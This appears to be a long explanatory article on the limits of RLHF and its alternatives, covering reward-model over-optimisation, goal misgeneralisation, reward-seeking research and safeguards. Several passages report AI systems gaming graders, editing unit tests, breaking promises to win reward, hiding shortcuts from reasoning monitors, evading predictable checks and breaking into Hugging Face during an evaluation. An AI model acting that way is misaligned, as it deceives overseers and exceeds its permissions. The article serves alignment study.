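The true reward peaks near d = 2.7. By about d = 7.4 the gain is gone, and beyond that the model is worse than before training, even though its score from the small reward model may still be rising. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a modest fall in β moves it to a much higher d. If β were 0.25, the peak would be near d = 20, with a true reward of about 5. In the experiments, α hardly changed with the size of the reward model while β fell smoothly, so larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the true reward peaked.

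The researchers trace the two constants to different kinds of error. If a reward model's errors were random noise, training would partly favor answers whose scores were too high by chance. If the noise had the same variance as the true reward, half of any rise in the score would be real, and the true reward would never fall. They attribute the fall that does occur mainly to answers unlike the training data, where features such as length no longer correlate with quality.

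They also tested best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. For this method, the formula is d(α − βd). They chose it using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The main limitation is that the experiment treated the large reward model as correct by definition, so it leaves out human raters' errors. The main runs also had no KL penalty.

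### What later experiments changed

The same formula fits methods with no separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. The rise and fall also appears when the reward comes from a written checklist. In a medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the independent score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the training score climbed to 72%.

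Some imperfect proxies don't produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. The model still ranks the answers perfectly, so selecting the highest-scoring one does no harm.

A KL penalty can also turn the fall into a plateau. When Wang and colleagues used one, the true reward stopped improving but then fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in score was not real improvement. This fits an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues, in a separate set of runs, that KL penalties acted like early stopping. The penalty limited how far the model moved along the curve without improving the curve. Developers can therefore avoid the collapse fairly easily, but they still cannot rely on the score to measure how much the model has improved.

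Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more ratings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the raters, and they trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If the gain followed this formula exactly, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by only about 40%. It also implies that developers should let K grow only as fast as log M, since going further risks over-optimisation. The researchers tested the rule by selecting and reweighting finished answers, and have yet to try it with human ratings or with actual training of the language model.

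### Why accurate reward models can train bad models

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, one advantage of RLHF is that developers can evaluate the reward model on its own. The usual test measures how often the model picks the better of two answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of this kind, and its successor RewardBench 2, which adds new human prompts, choices among four answers and checks against later performance.

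A reward model can compare most pairs of answers correctly and still make the errors that matter most. For example, it could rank 99 answers perfectly but give its highest score to the hundredth, which is nonsense. It would get 98% of all pairs right, yet a system that always picks the top-scoring answer would pick the nonsense every time.

Experiments in 2026 found similar gaps. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language-model judges that scored about equally on three standard benchmarks. The model trained with one judge kept improving, while the performance of the model trained with the other collapsed. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared creative-writing judges that reason before choosing with judges that choose immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but models trained with the other judges wrote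 better stories in seven of eight matched comparisons. A larger AI judge, itself trained on Reddit votes, decided which stories were better, and a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

Better tests help somewhat. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each ranking error by how much it would harm training. This usually predicts the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with their ranking after reinforcement learning, where 1 would be perfect. The correlations for two other benchmarks were 0.03 and 0.14. Casper and colleagues may be right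 that this problem is tractable, but it was still unsolved three years later.

### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy, and a common one, is to retrain the reward model on new ratings. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, adds βd log k to the true reward. In the example, two stages would leave a gain of about 2.6 at d = 7.4, where a single stage leaves none. Each further stage adds less, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports diminishing gains in practice too.

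Developers can also train several reward models and distrust answers that the models score differently. Such ensembles reduce over-optimisation but do not eliminate it. Wang and colleagues note that reward models with the same pretraining tend to make the same errors, and their experiment suggests that different pretraining is not always enough. Their Qwen-based and Llama-based reward models gave higher scores to different styles, but neither reliably scored correct answers above incorrect ones, so combining them would not have fixed that problem.

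Another approach is to score different goals separately. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the response pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness ratings did so 3.7% of the time, but was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. Developers could train a model for each goal and combine the scores openly, if they know which goal each rating served.

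When nobody recorded the goal, the researchers propose using a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. In their best version, using a score near the bottom of the range cut harmful choices to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. They tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

Researchers who study voting rules are trying to make the aggregation itself fairer. The *Representation-Rationalizability* paper reports a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy, who reweight the comparisons so that the fitted ranking respects unanimous preferences, and majority preferences where these form a consistent ranking. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a similar reweighting that limits the influence of near-duplicate answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving each group influence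 in proportion to its size. None of these rules gives everyone what they want, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that choosing one deliberately would at least make the trade-off visible.

During training, Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of answers, replacing the reward model's score with a more reliable one and deducting a penalty if the original was much too high. With the average penalty held constant, checking 20% of answers worked better than checking 2% with larger penalties. Independent AI judges preferred the trained model's answers about 4 percentage points more often with the 20% checks. When a fixed rule selected suspicious answers for checking, a small excess of answers appeared just below the rule's threshold, a first sign that models can learn to evade predictable checks.

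## The trained model: bad behaviour despite good rewards

Even a perfect reward model can only score the situations that come up in training. Casper and colleagues list six problems with the trained model and two more that come from training it together with the reward model. They class six of the eight as tractable, including vulnerability to adversarial inputs and the instability of reinforcement learning, whose results can depend on random starting conditions. The other two, which they class as fundamental, are that a model can do badly in situations unlike its training and that optimal agents tend to seek power.

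### Goals that coincide in training

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a system that earned a reward for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run right. The reward was correct every time, but getting the coin and running right earned the same reward in every level, so nothing in training favoured one over the other. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the coin is somewhere else.

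In what researchers call goal misgeneralisation, a system remains competent but pursues something that only coincided with the intended goal in training. Casper and colleagues cite a scenario in which a system trained with RLHF learns to pursue whatever produces its reward. A model that aims for high ratings gives the same answers as one that aims to help, as long as the raters catch every bad answer.

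Developers can reduce the problem by moving the coin in some of the levels, so the RLHF paper calls the label "fundamental" marginal here. It keeps the label because no finite set of examples can cover every situation a model may meet. This limit applies to machine learning in general, so replacing RLHF would not remove the problem.

The training history also affects which goal a system learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features of the environment influence what the agents later pursue.

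### Which behaviours spread

RLHF starts from a language model that has already been trained at length. If the model's confident answers already tend to be correct, the reward model may learn to reward confidence, which training will then reinforce. Casper and colleagues consider such inherited biases tractable because developers can improve the starting model.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a way to predict which inherited behaviours will grow. It concerns GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In its simplest form, the rule is

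change in log-odds per batch = c × g

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of answers that show the behaviour to answers that do not. The advantage g is how much better answers with the behaviour score, in standard deviations within the group, and c is a learning constant that the researchers fitted to a single run. If c × g stays at 0.05, a behaviour that starts in 10% of answers reaches 50% after about 44 batches, and one that starts in 1% takes about 92. A behaviour that never occurs cannot spread, as in Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy.

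The report confirms that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helps predict its behaviour afterwards, but finds that how often a behaviour occurs can change greatly during training. When the researchers changed the reward function, the rule accurately predicted how misbehaviour would be suppressed.

A behaviour can also spread without contributing to the score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which divides the change in a trait's average level into two parts:

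change in average = selection + transmission

Selection is the covariance between the trait and how strongly training boosts each answer. Transmission is any change in the trait within the same answers, which can happen because the model's internal processing changes. Selection therefore increases a trait that merely occurs more often in high-scoring answers, much as it did with running right in the coin game.

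The researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems, using an automatic check of the answers as the reward, and tracked features of its internal activations. They followed three in detail: one initially correlated with high reward, one with low reward and one with neither. Across three runs, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, but not reliably with the size. The features levelled off early while accuracy kept rising. These measurements cover small internal features in a narrow task, and they don't show that a dangerous goal would spread in the same way.

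### Loss of variety

Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers more alike, an effect researchers call mode collapse. A pretrained model learns to produce each continuation about as often as it occurs in the training text. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for giving the highest-scoring answer as often as possible.

Suppose a model writes stories about doctors and makes half of them women. If the reward model scores stories about male doctors just 0.2 points higher, the ideal policy makes 88% of the doctors men when β, the weight of the penalty for drift, is 0.1, and 98% when β is 0.05. If the scores were equal, the ideal policy would keep the even split.

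Some loss of variety is useful. Casper and colleagues point out that an assistant that is 90% sure of something should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" nine times in ten and "no" once. But they also report that models expressed a narrower range of political views after RLHF, and that RLHF harmed GPT-4's calibration, which is how closely the probabilities it assigns to answers match how often those answers are right. They consider the problem tractable because developers can use forms of reinforcement learning that aim for a chosen mix of answers.

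Less variety also gives the model less to learn from. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, the average reward rises at a rate of c × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of scores within a group of answers. If all the answers score the same, σ is zero and training stops making progress. The report says training can improve the model only to roughly the level it could already reach with several attempts at each problem.

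The problem also occurs without human raters. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies it under the name "strategy collapse" in models that learn from automatically checked answers. Its mathematical analysis groups answers by strategy and derives when one way of carrying out a strategy becomes more common and when the model stops using it.

### When the two models shape each other's data

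When a model's answers become less varied, errors in the reward model are harder to correct. Developers usually collect new ratings during training, but the answers being rated have already been shaped by the old reward model. Casper and colleagues write that features the reward model scores too high become more common in the data, while features it scores too low disappear.

For example, a reward model might overrate apologies and underrate worked examples. Raters who compare two answers can correct how it scores apologies only if one answer apologises and the other does not. When half of all answers apologise, about 500 of every 1,000 random pairs differ in this way. When 99% apologise, only about 20 do. Similarly, when only 1% of answers include a worked example, only about 20 pairs can help correct how the model scores them. The company could buy many more ratings and still learn little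 about either mistake.

Developers must also decide how often to collect new ratings. Collecting them too often wastes information in the existing ratings. If developers wait too long, the model moves into regions where its reward is unreliable, and they may not notice without new human ratings from those regions. Two warning signs are how far the model has drifted from its starting point and how much several reward models disagree.

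The RLHF paper classes the feedback loop as tractable because, it argues, training both models at the same time, or "other strategies", can mitigate it. This justification is thin because the paper's main text describes the loop as a result of training the two together. Deliberately collecting ratings of answers that the current model rarely gives would address the cause more directly.

### Do optimal agents seek power?

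The claim that optimal agents tend to seek power rests largely on a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). Turner, Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether fears of power-seeking AI had a mathematical basis or came from treating machines like people, as sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador had argued.

They consider an agent that moves among finitely many states by choosing from finitely many actions, where the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and action. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

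power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the most total reward the agent can expect from there on. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula averages over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction rescales the result to the range of a single reward. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

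The theorem compares how many reward functions make each choice optimal. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or carry on and settle in one of three other final states, and only the long-run reward matters. For any reward function that gives shutdown the highest reward, swapping that reward with the reward for each other state in turn produces three reward functions under which carrying on is better. Carrying on is therefore optimal for three times as many reward functions as shutting down. Turner and colleagues prove that similar symmetries exist in many environments where something can shut down or destroy the agent.

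The proof establishes little about any particular reward function. Developers don't choose one at random, and an agent whose reward is highest for shutting down will, if optimal, shut down. The proof also concerns optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left extending it to the policies systems actually learn for future work. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result to nearly optimal policies. But a language model may be far from optimal for its reward if it stays close to its starting point and training can only reinforce behaviour it already shows.

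The formal notion of power also doesn't fit chatbots well. In standard RLHF, the reward model scores one finished answer. If each state is the text so far, ending the answer leads to a single final text, while continuing it keeps many final texts possible. "Power" then means the freedom to keep writing, which has nothing to do with control over people.

Casper and colleagues suggest that a question-answering model would have an incentive to steer users away from difficult topics. It would have that incentive only if the reward covered later turns of the conversation, rather than each answer separately. They also give sycophancy as an example of power-seeking, but the simpler explanation is that raters reward agreement directly. Their only reason for calling power-seeking a fundamental problem is that power is "instrumentally useful for agents". That is plausible for a system that acts over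 many steps and has other ways to reach its goal, but it does not show that RLHF produces such a system.

### From reward hacking to reward-seeking

Evidence about what training does to real models is more informative than the theorem, and much of the recent work concerns reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will score highly and acts on that, whether or not its developers wanted the result.

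| Example | Reward hacking | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| A boat in a game spins in circles because this earns points | Yes | No |
| A model considers faking a software test but expects the grader to notice, so it does the task properly | No | Yes |
| A model decides that faking the test will score higher, and fakes it | Yes | Yes |
| A model does the task properly without thinking about the score | No | No |

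A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to catch bad behaviour looks the same as one that simply does the task, at least while the grader is competent. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, further trained versions of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. These taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The researchers then checked whose wishes the model followed.

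The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), compares four versions of a model from early to late in a single training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. Apollo Research concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. The experiment shows this for only one run, and the model OpenAI released had further training.

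*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Both results could be right if the effect depends on the amount or kind of training, so the o3 finding may not hold for every model.

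Misbehaviour can also spread beyond the tasks in which a model learned to cheat. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking in realistic training can lead to broader misalignment. Meinke sees a more recent example in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded that break-in, so the agents must have generalised from a pursuit of high scores. METR's investigation partly supports this, as it found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them. But the incident had no control group, so it cannot show which part of training produced the motive.

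### Why more varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* offers a possible explanation for reward-seeking. In its toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

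A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment appears in 1 of every 10 answers there, while reward-seeking appears in 1 of every 10,000 answers everywhere. Each batch in which a strategy works multiplies its frequency, relative to ordinary answers, by e^0.05, or about 1.05. After 200 batches in a single environment, both have grown by the same factor, so the trick is still 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking. If the 200 batches are instead spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, training reinforces each trick in only 20 batches but reward-seeking in all 200. Reward-seeking then ends up about eight times as common as the trick in each environment.

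This assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to the others. If the model learns a separate way of scoring well with each grader, the advantage disappears. The calculation also leaves out the intended behaviour. Trying to do each task well is a strategy that works in every environment too, and reward-seeking outscores it only where the grader is wrong.

Researchers disagree about how likely reward-seeking is. Meinke, a co-author of the Apollo framework, writes that current models are already "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers it "far from certain" that motivations of this general kind will arise. It cites inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it does not teach the model to disobey. With such techniques, a model with the intended motives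 could score almost as well as a reward-seeker, so training would do little to favour reward-seeking.

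## Which limits remain when human raters are replaced

Developers no longer need a person for every judgement. AI systems can compare answers, programs can check them, and a written document can set out how a model should behave. These methods test the RLHF paper's main distinction, between problems that are fundamental to RLHF and those that are not, because a fundamental problem should ease when a developer uses another method.

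### What "fundamental" means

Because better RLHF cannot overcome a fundamental problem, Casper and colleagues conclude that developers should either avoid RLHF or compensate with other safeguards. (The paper twice describes the fundamental problems as ones that "could be fully addressed with RLHF", but its closing discussion makes clear that "could" should read "could not".)

The authors call the line between the two classes "soft" and five of the 23 entries "marginal". An appendix gives their reasons.

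| Marginal problem | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raters make simple mistakes | Tractable | Better working conditions and checks help, but some mistakes will always remain |
| Attackers can make the trained model fail | Tractable | Robust training helps, but nobody has managed to guarantee robustness against realistic attacks |
| One person's values are hard to express as a reward | Fundamental | Better modelling helps, but cannot capture context perfectly |
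| Reward models generalise badly from correct ratings | Fundamental | Better sampling helps, but a finite sample cannot cover every case |
| Trained models do badly in unfamiliar situations | Fundamental | Better sampling helps, but a finite sample cannot cover every case |

Better practice reduces the problem in all five cases but doesn't eliminate it, yet two cases have one label and three have the other. At least 12 problems are "fundamental" if the word means that a problem can never disappear completely, but at most seven are if it means that better practice makes little difference.

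The label "fundamental" also doesn't identify the problems peculiar to RLHF. The paper describes the two problems of training the reward model and the policy together as "rather unique to RLHF", and classes both as tractable. Most of the fundamental problems affect other methods too. Hand-written rewards can also lead to reward hacking, and the power-seeking theorem does not depend on where the reward comes from.

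The clearest limit that remains is the diversity of people's values, which Casper and colleagues regard as a problem for AI alignment in general. They draw a comparison with democracy, which also doesn't give everyone what they want, though people tend to accept it more readily than less democratic systems. No method will eliminate disagreements, but a developer can therefore still ask whether a method settles them acceptably.

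If a problem is "fundamental to RLHF", better raters and larger reward models may not be enough to solve it. But this is a weak reason to switch to another method unless that method avoids the problem.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work that popularised RLHF, accepts much of this diagnosis. He expected simple versions of the method to run into trouble, because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an action, and because a system might behave well until it can do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. But he saw RLHF as a basic first step towards more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate more capable systems. Both build on RLHF's central idea of learning from costly evaluations. Christiano considers it an open question whether the difficulties become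 fatal before AI has transformed society.

### Four alternatives to human ratings

In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which takes much of its feedback from an AI system. The developer writes a list of principles. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using one of these principles and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The developer trains a reward model on these choices and continues as in RLHF. In the original version, people still judged which answers were more helpful.

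An AI judge is cheap and does not get tired, but it replaces the raters' errors with its own. Casper and colleagues cite three experiments in which people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. They also point out that someone has to make sure the judge itself is aligned, so AI feedback cannot be a complete solution. The sycophancy in OLMo's training data came from AI-written answers, which shows that errors can enter without any human rater.

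Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the raters but drops the separate reward model. It starts from the ideal policy for RLHF:

π(answer) = π₀(answer) × e^(r̂(answer)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r̂(answer) = β log[π(answer)/π₀(answer)] + β log Z

Every policy therefore implies a reward for each answer. Z is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry rule compares them:

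P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

The developer adjusts π directly to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Suppose they pick A 73% of the time, the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, and β is 0.5. The two logarithms must then differ by 2, which makes A about 7.4 times as likely as B, or 88% against 12%. Ideal RLHF gives the same figures. DPO avoids unstable reinforcement learning, but it still learns from the raters' mistakes and combines their preferences by the same rule. In its usual form it also trains on a fixed set of answers, which may differ from those the model gives later.

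For mathematics and programming, a developer can replace human raters with a program. The model produces several answers to a problem, the program checks the final result or runs the code, and training reinforces the answers that pass. If the check is sound, a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward, which removes a problem that Casper and colleagues call fundamental. But this works only where somebody can write a check, and no program can determine whether advice to a grieving person was kind.

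Checks can also be wrong or easy to evade. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes two open models that Redwood Research trained on programming tasks, rewarding them for passing unit tests (small programs that check whether code works). Both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. The reward was an imperfect proxy even though no human had misjudged anything.

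A developer can also train a model on a specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave. In one version, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, the model first answers prompts that include the relevant rules. A judge that has the same rules discards answers that break them. The developer then trains the model on the remaining answers without showing it the rules, so that it learns to apply them unprompted. Reinforcement learning can follow, with the judge supplying the reward.

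A specification puts disagreements that an average score would hide into writing, where people can read and dispute them. But the people who write it decide whose values count. The model may also learn what the judge checks instead of what the rules are for. In a 2025 experiment by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, anti-scheming training of this kind carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

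| Method | Problems it removes | Problems it moves | Problems it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback from principles | Raters' fatigue; most of the cost of each judgement | Choice of raters becomes choice of principles and judge; hard tasks now test the judge's ability | Errors in the reward model, reward hacking, conflicting values |
| DPO | Unstable reinforcement learning; feedback between two models in training | Errors in the reward model become errors in the trained model's implied reward | Raters' mistakes, conflicting values, unfamiliar situations |
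| Rewards from a program | Misleading answers and disagreement between raters, where the check is sound | Errors in human judgement become errors in the check | Reward hacking, unfamiliar situations, loss of variety |
| Training on a specification | The need to infer every rule from examples | Choice of raters becomes choice of authors; vague preferences become vague rules | The judge's errors, unfamiliar situations, conflicting values |

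None of the four alternatives removes reward hacking or the risk of failure in unfamiliar situations. They help most clearly with the problems of human judgement, and the gains are largest on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### What developers used in 2026

Documents from 2026 show that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used reinforcement learning with graders, though much of the detail comes from accounts of what went wrong. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that leading laboratories were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and training models extensively on programming. It also cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, which describes early versions of the model speculating about what a grader would probably check. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that Google's model tried in rare cases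 to game its grading during training.

Developers still use human judgement. OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings in 2025, and it also publishes a specification for its models. Developers can combine all of these methods in one model, so it may be unclear which method caused a fault in the model's behaviour.

### Whose preferences does the model follow?

A model can learn to match an automated grader's preferences, just as it can learn to match a human rater's. In their study of o3, Højmark and colleagues used invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, to describe the grader's preferences to the model, because it might disbelieve a statement in a prompt or recognise it as a test. They used about 9,200 documents for each copy of the model. None showed an AI system acting on the preferences described, so the model could not simply imitate one.

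Documents about a single party gave misleading results in early trials. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain style of code. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other and trained a second copy with their preferences reversed. Their basic measure was

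gap = R(grader prefers f, other party opposes f) − R(grader opposes f, other party prefers f)

where R is the share of answers that have the feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Most of the features were trivial, such as double instead of single quotation marks, so that no choice was better on its merits.

The researchers made 36 such copies of each of the four versions of o3 and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks. On average, later versions shifted towards the grader whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. They changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The shift was clear in two of the four task sets that the researchers examined most closely, but results were mixed in the other two.

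Another experiment tested honesty. A supervisor made the model promise not to use a file-editing tool, and breaking the promise was the way to complete the task. When the documents described leaders who wanted honesty and a grader that rewarded finished tasks, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, the rate was 9%. The corresponding rates for the early version were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

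The late version broke its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents. Documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership preferred finished tasks. Its honesty in this test therefore depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

The comparison between versions is stronger evidence than any single percentage, because flaws in the documents would not explain why later versions responded more. The method could still miss reward-seeking in another model. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly to get reliable results, so finding no effect might only mean that the fine-tuning had failed. Most of their tasks were also short and simple. They did not compare o3 with a similar model trained on human ratings, so the study does not show that automated grading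 produces more reward-seeking than RLHF.

Reward-seeking may be harder to correct than the mistake in the coin game, where moving the coin helps, because every new training task comes with a grader, and a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on that task too. Training penalises the strategy only when the model predicts wrongly or the grader can detect that the model is seeking reward.

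### When a penalty reaches the model's reasoning

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of misbehaviour. In some of the o3 examples, the model wrote that it would break its promise because it expected the grader to reward the result. This evidence is useful only if training has not taught the model to leave signs of misbehaviour out of its reasoning.

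Dragan and Popa describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

Under the penalty, the model could raise its score by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. It already took some shortcuts without mentioning them, so training could reinforce this behaviour. Like a rater's approval, the reward was an imperfect proxy because it depended partly on what the grader could see.

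This happened by accident in one training run, so the effect may be a different size in other models. Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy does not guarantee that the written reasoning is complete. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* recounts that Anthropic used a monitor to read Claude Opus 4.8's activations. Anthropic found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned one.

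### Safeguards that fail in different ways

Casper and colleagues recommend several safeguards rather than a single replacement for RLHF. The safeguards should have uncorrelated failures, so that one catches what another misses, which they compare to stacking slices of Swiss cheese so that the holes do not line up. Their suggestions include training against deliberately difficult inputs, detecting unusual inputs, having people inside and outside the company test the model, and studying the model's internals.

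Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous answers. If their failures are independent, only 0.1% of dangerous answers get past all three. If half of each safeguard's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, about 5% get through, or 50 times as many. A fourth safeguard with the same blind spot would barely lower that figure.

Developers have adopted the idea of layering safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists model training alongside safeguards that operate while the model is in use, monitoring after launch, controls on the AI system itself and restricted access for trusted users. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* uses the same Swiss cheese image for the safeguards on its robots. But readers cannot tell from a list of safeguards how often they fail together.

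Many of RLHF's problems also affect other methods, so Casper and colleagues warn in the RLHF paper that safeguards with uncorrelated failures "may be hard to find". An AI judge built from the same pretrained model as the system it grades may share that system's mistakes. A reward-seeking model could defeat several safeguards at once, because if it recognises what its graders check, it may do well in both safety training and safety tests without adopting the intended goals.

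Developers can at least avoid creating such connections themselves. If they train a model on the same signal they use to monitor it, the model can learn to satisfy the monitor, as happened in Google's accidental run. If they keep written reasoning out of the reward, they can monitor that reasoning without having directly trained the model to pass the check.

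## Testing by questions and answers alone

In early 2024, outsiders could usually check a developer's safeguards only by querying the model. Casper and colleagues made five criticisms of such black-box audits in their paper on audit access. Cathy O'Neil, who carries out these audits at her own company, responded to all five a few weeks later in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She called all of them wrong, although she accepted three as accurate descriptions and denied only that they described faults.

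### Five charges and an auditor's replies

Casper and colleagues first object that black-box tests do not generalise. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. These tests have proved unreliable at finding failures outside the usual test sets, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off). O'Neil replies that she looks at how the system treated actual people rather than guessing, using all the historical data she can get, either from companies or through regulators who insist on it. She considers "understanding" an unattainable goal and says that even the programmers don't understand their algorithms.

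Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying a system's components separately. A chatbot may combine a model with filters that block certain inputs or outputs, and an auditor who sees a refusal can't tell which of them produced it. O'Neil agrees, but says an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where. If an algorithm treats black patients badly, as one from the US health-care company Optum did, an audit only has to show this. Her reply works well for harm that has already happened, but less well when the auditor has to judge whether a chatbot will stay safe once somebody gets round the filter.

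One objection to black-box tests is that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. Another is that a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those cases alone. O'Neil does not care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a well-designed battery of tests. When a reader worried that this amounted to box-ticking, she replied that every system needs constant monitoring, however well people think they understand it. Her position answers the first objection, at least where the tests cover the harms that matter. It does not answer the second, although records of real decisions would be much harder to game.

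Black-box methods are also weak at explaining decisions. Auditors can change an input and watch how the output responds, but this often fails to identify what caused a decision. When language models explain their own decisions, their reasons tend not to match how they reached those decisions. O'Neil thinks explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense" and would rather test for harm. That priority is sensible for an auditor who compares groups, but Casper and colleagues note that people harmed by an automated decision may have a legal right to an explanation, for instance in the European Union. Those people can't learn what happened in their own case from a comparison of groups.

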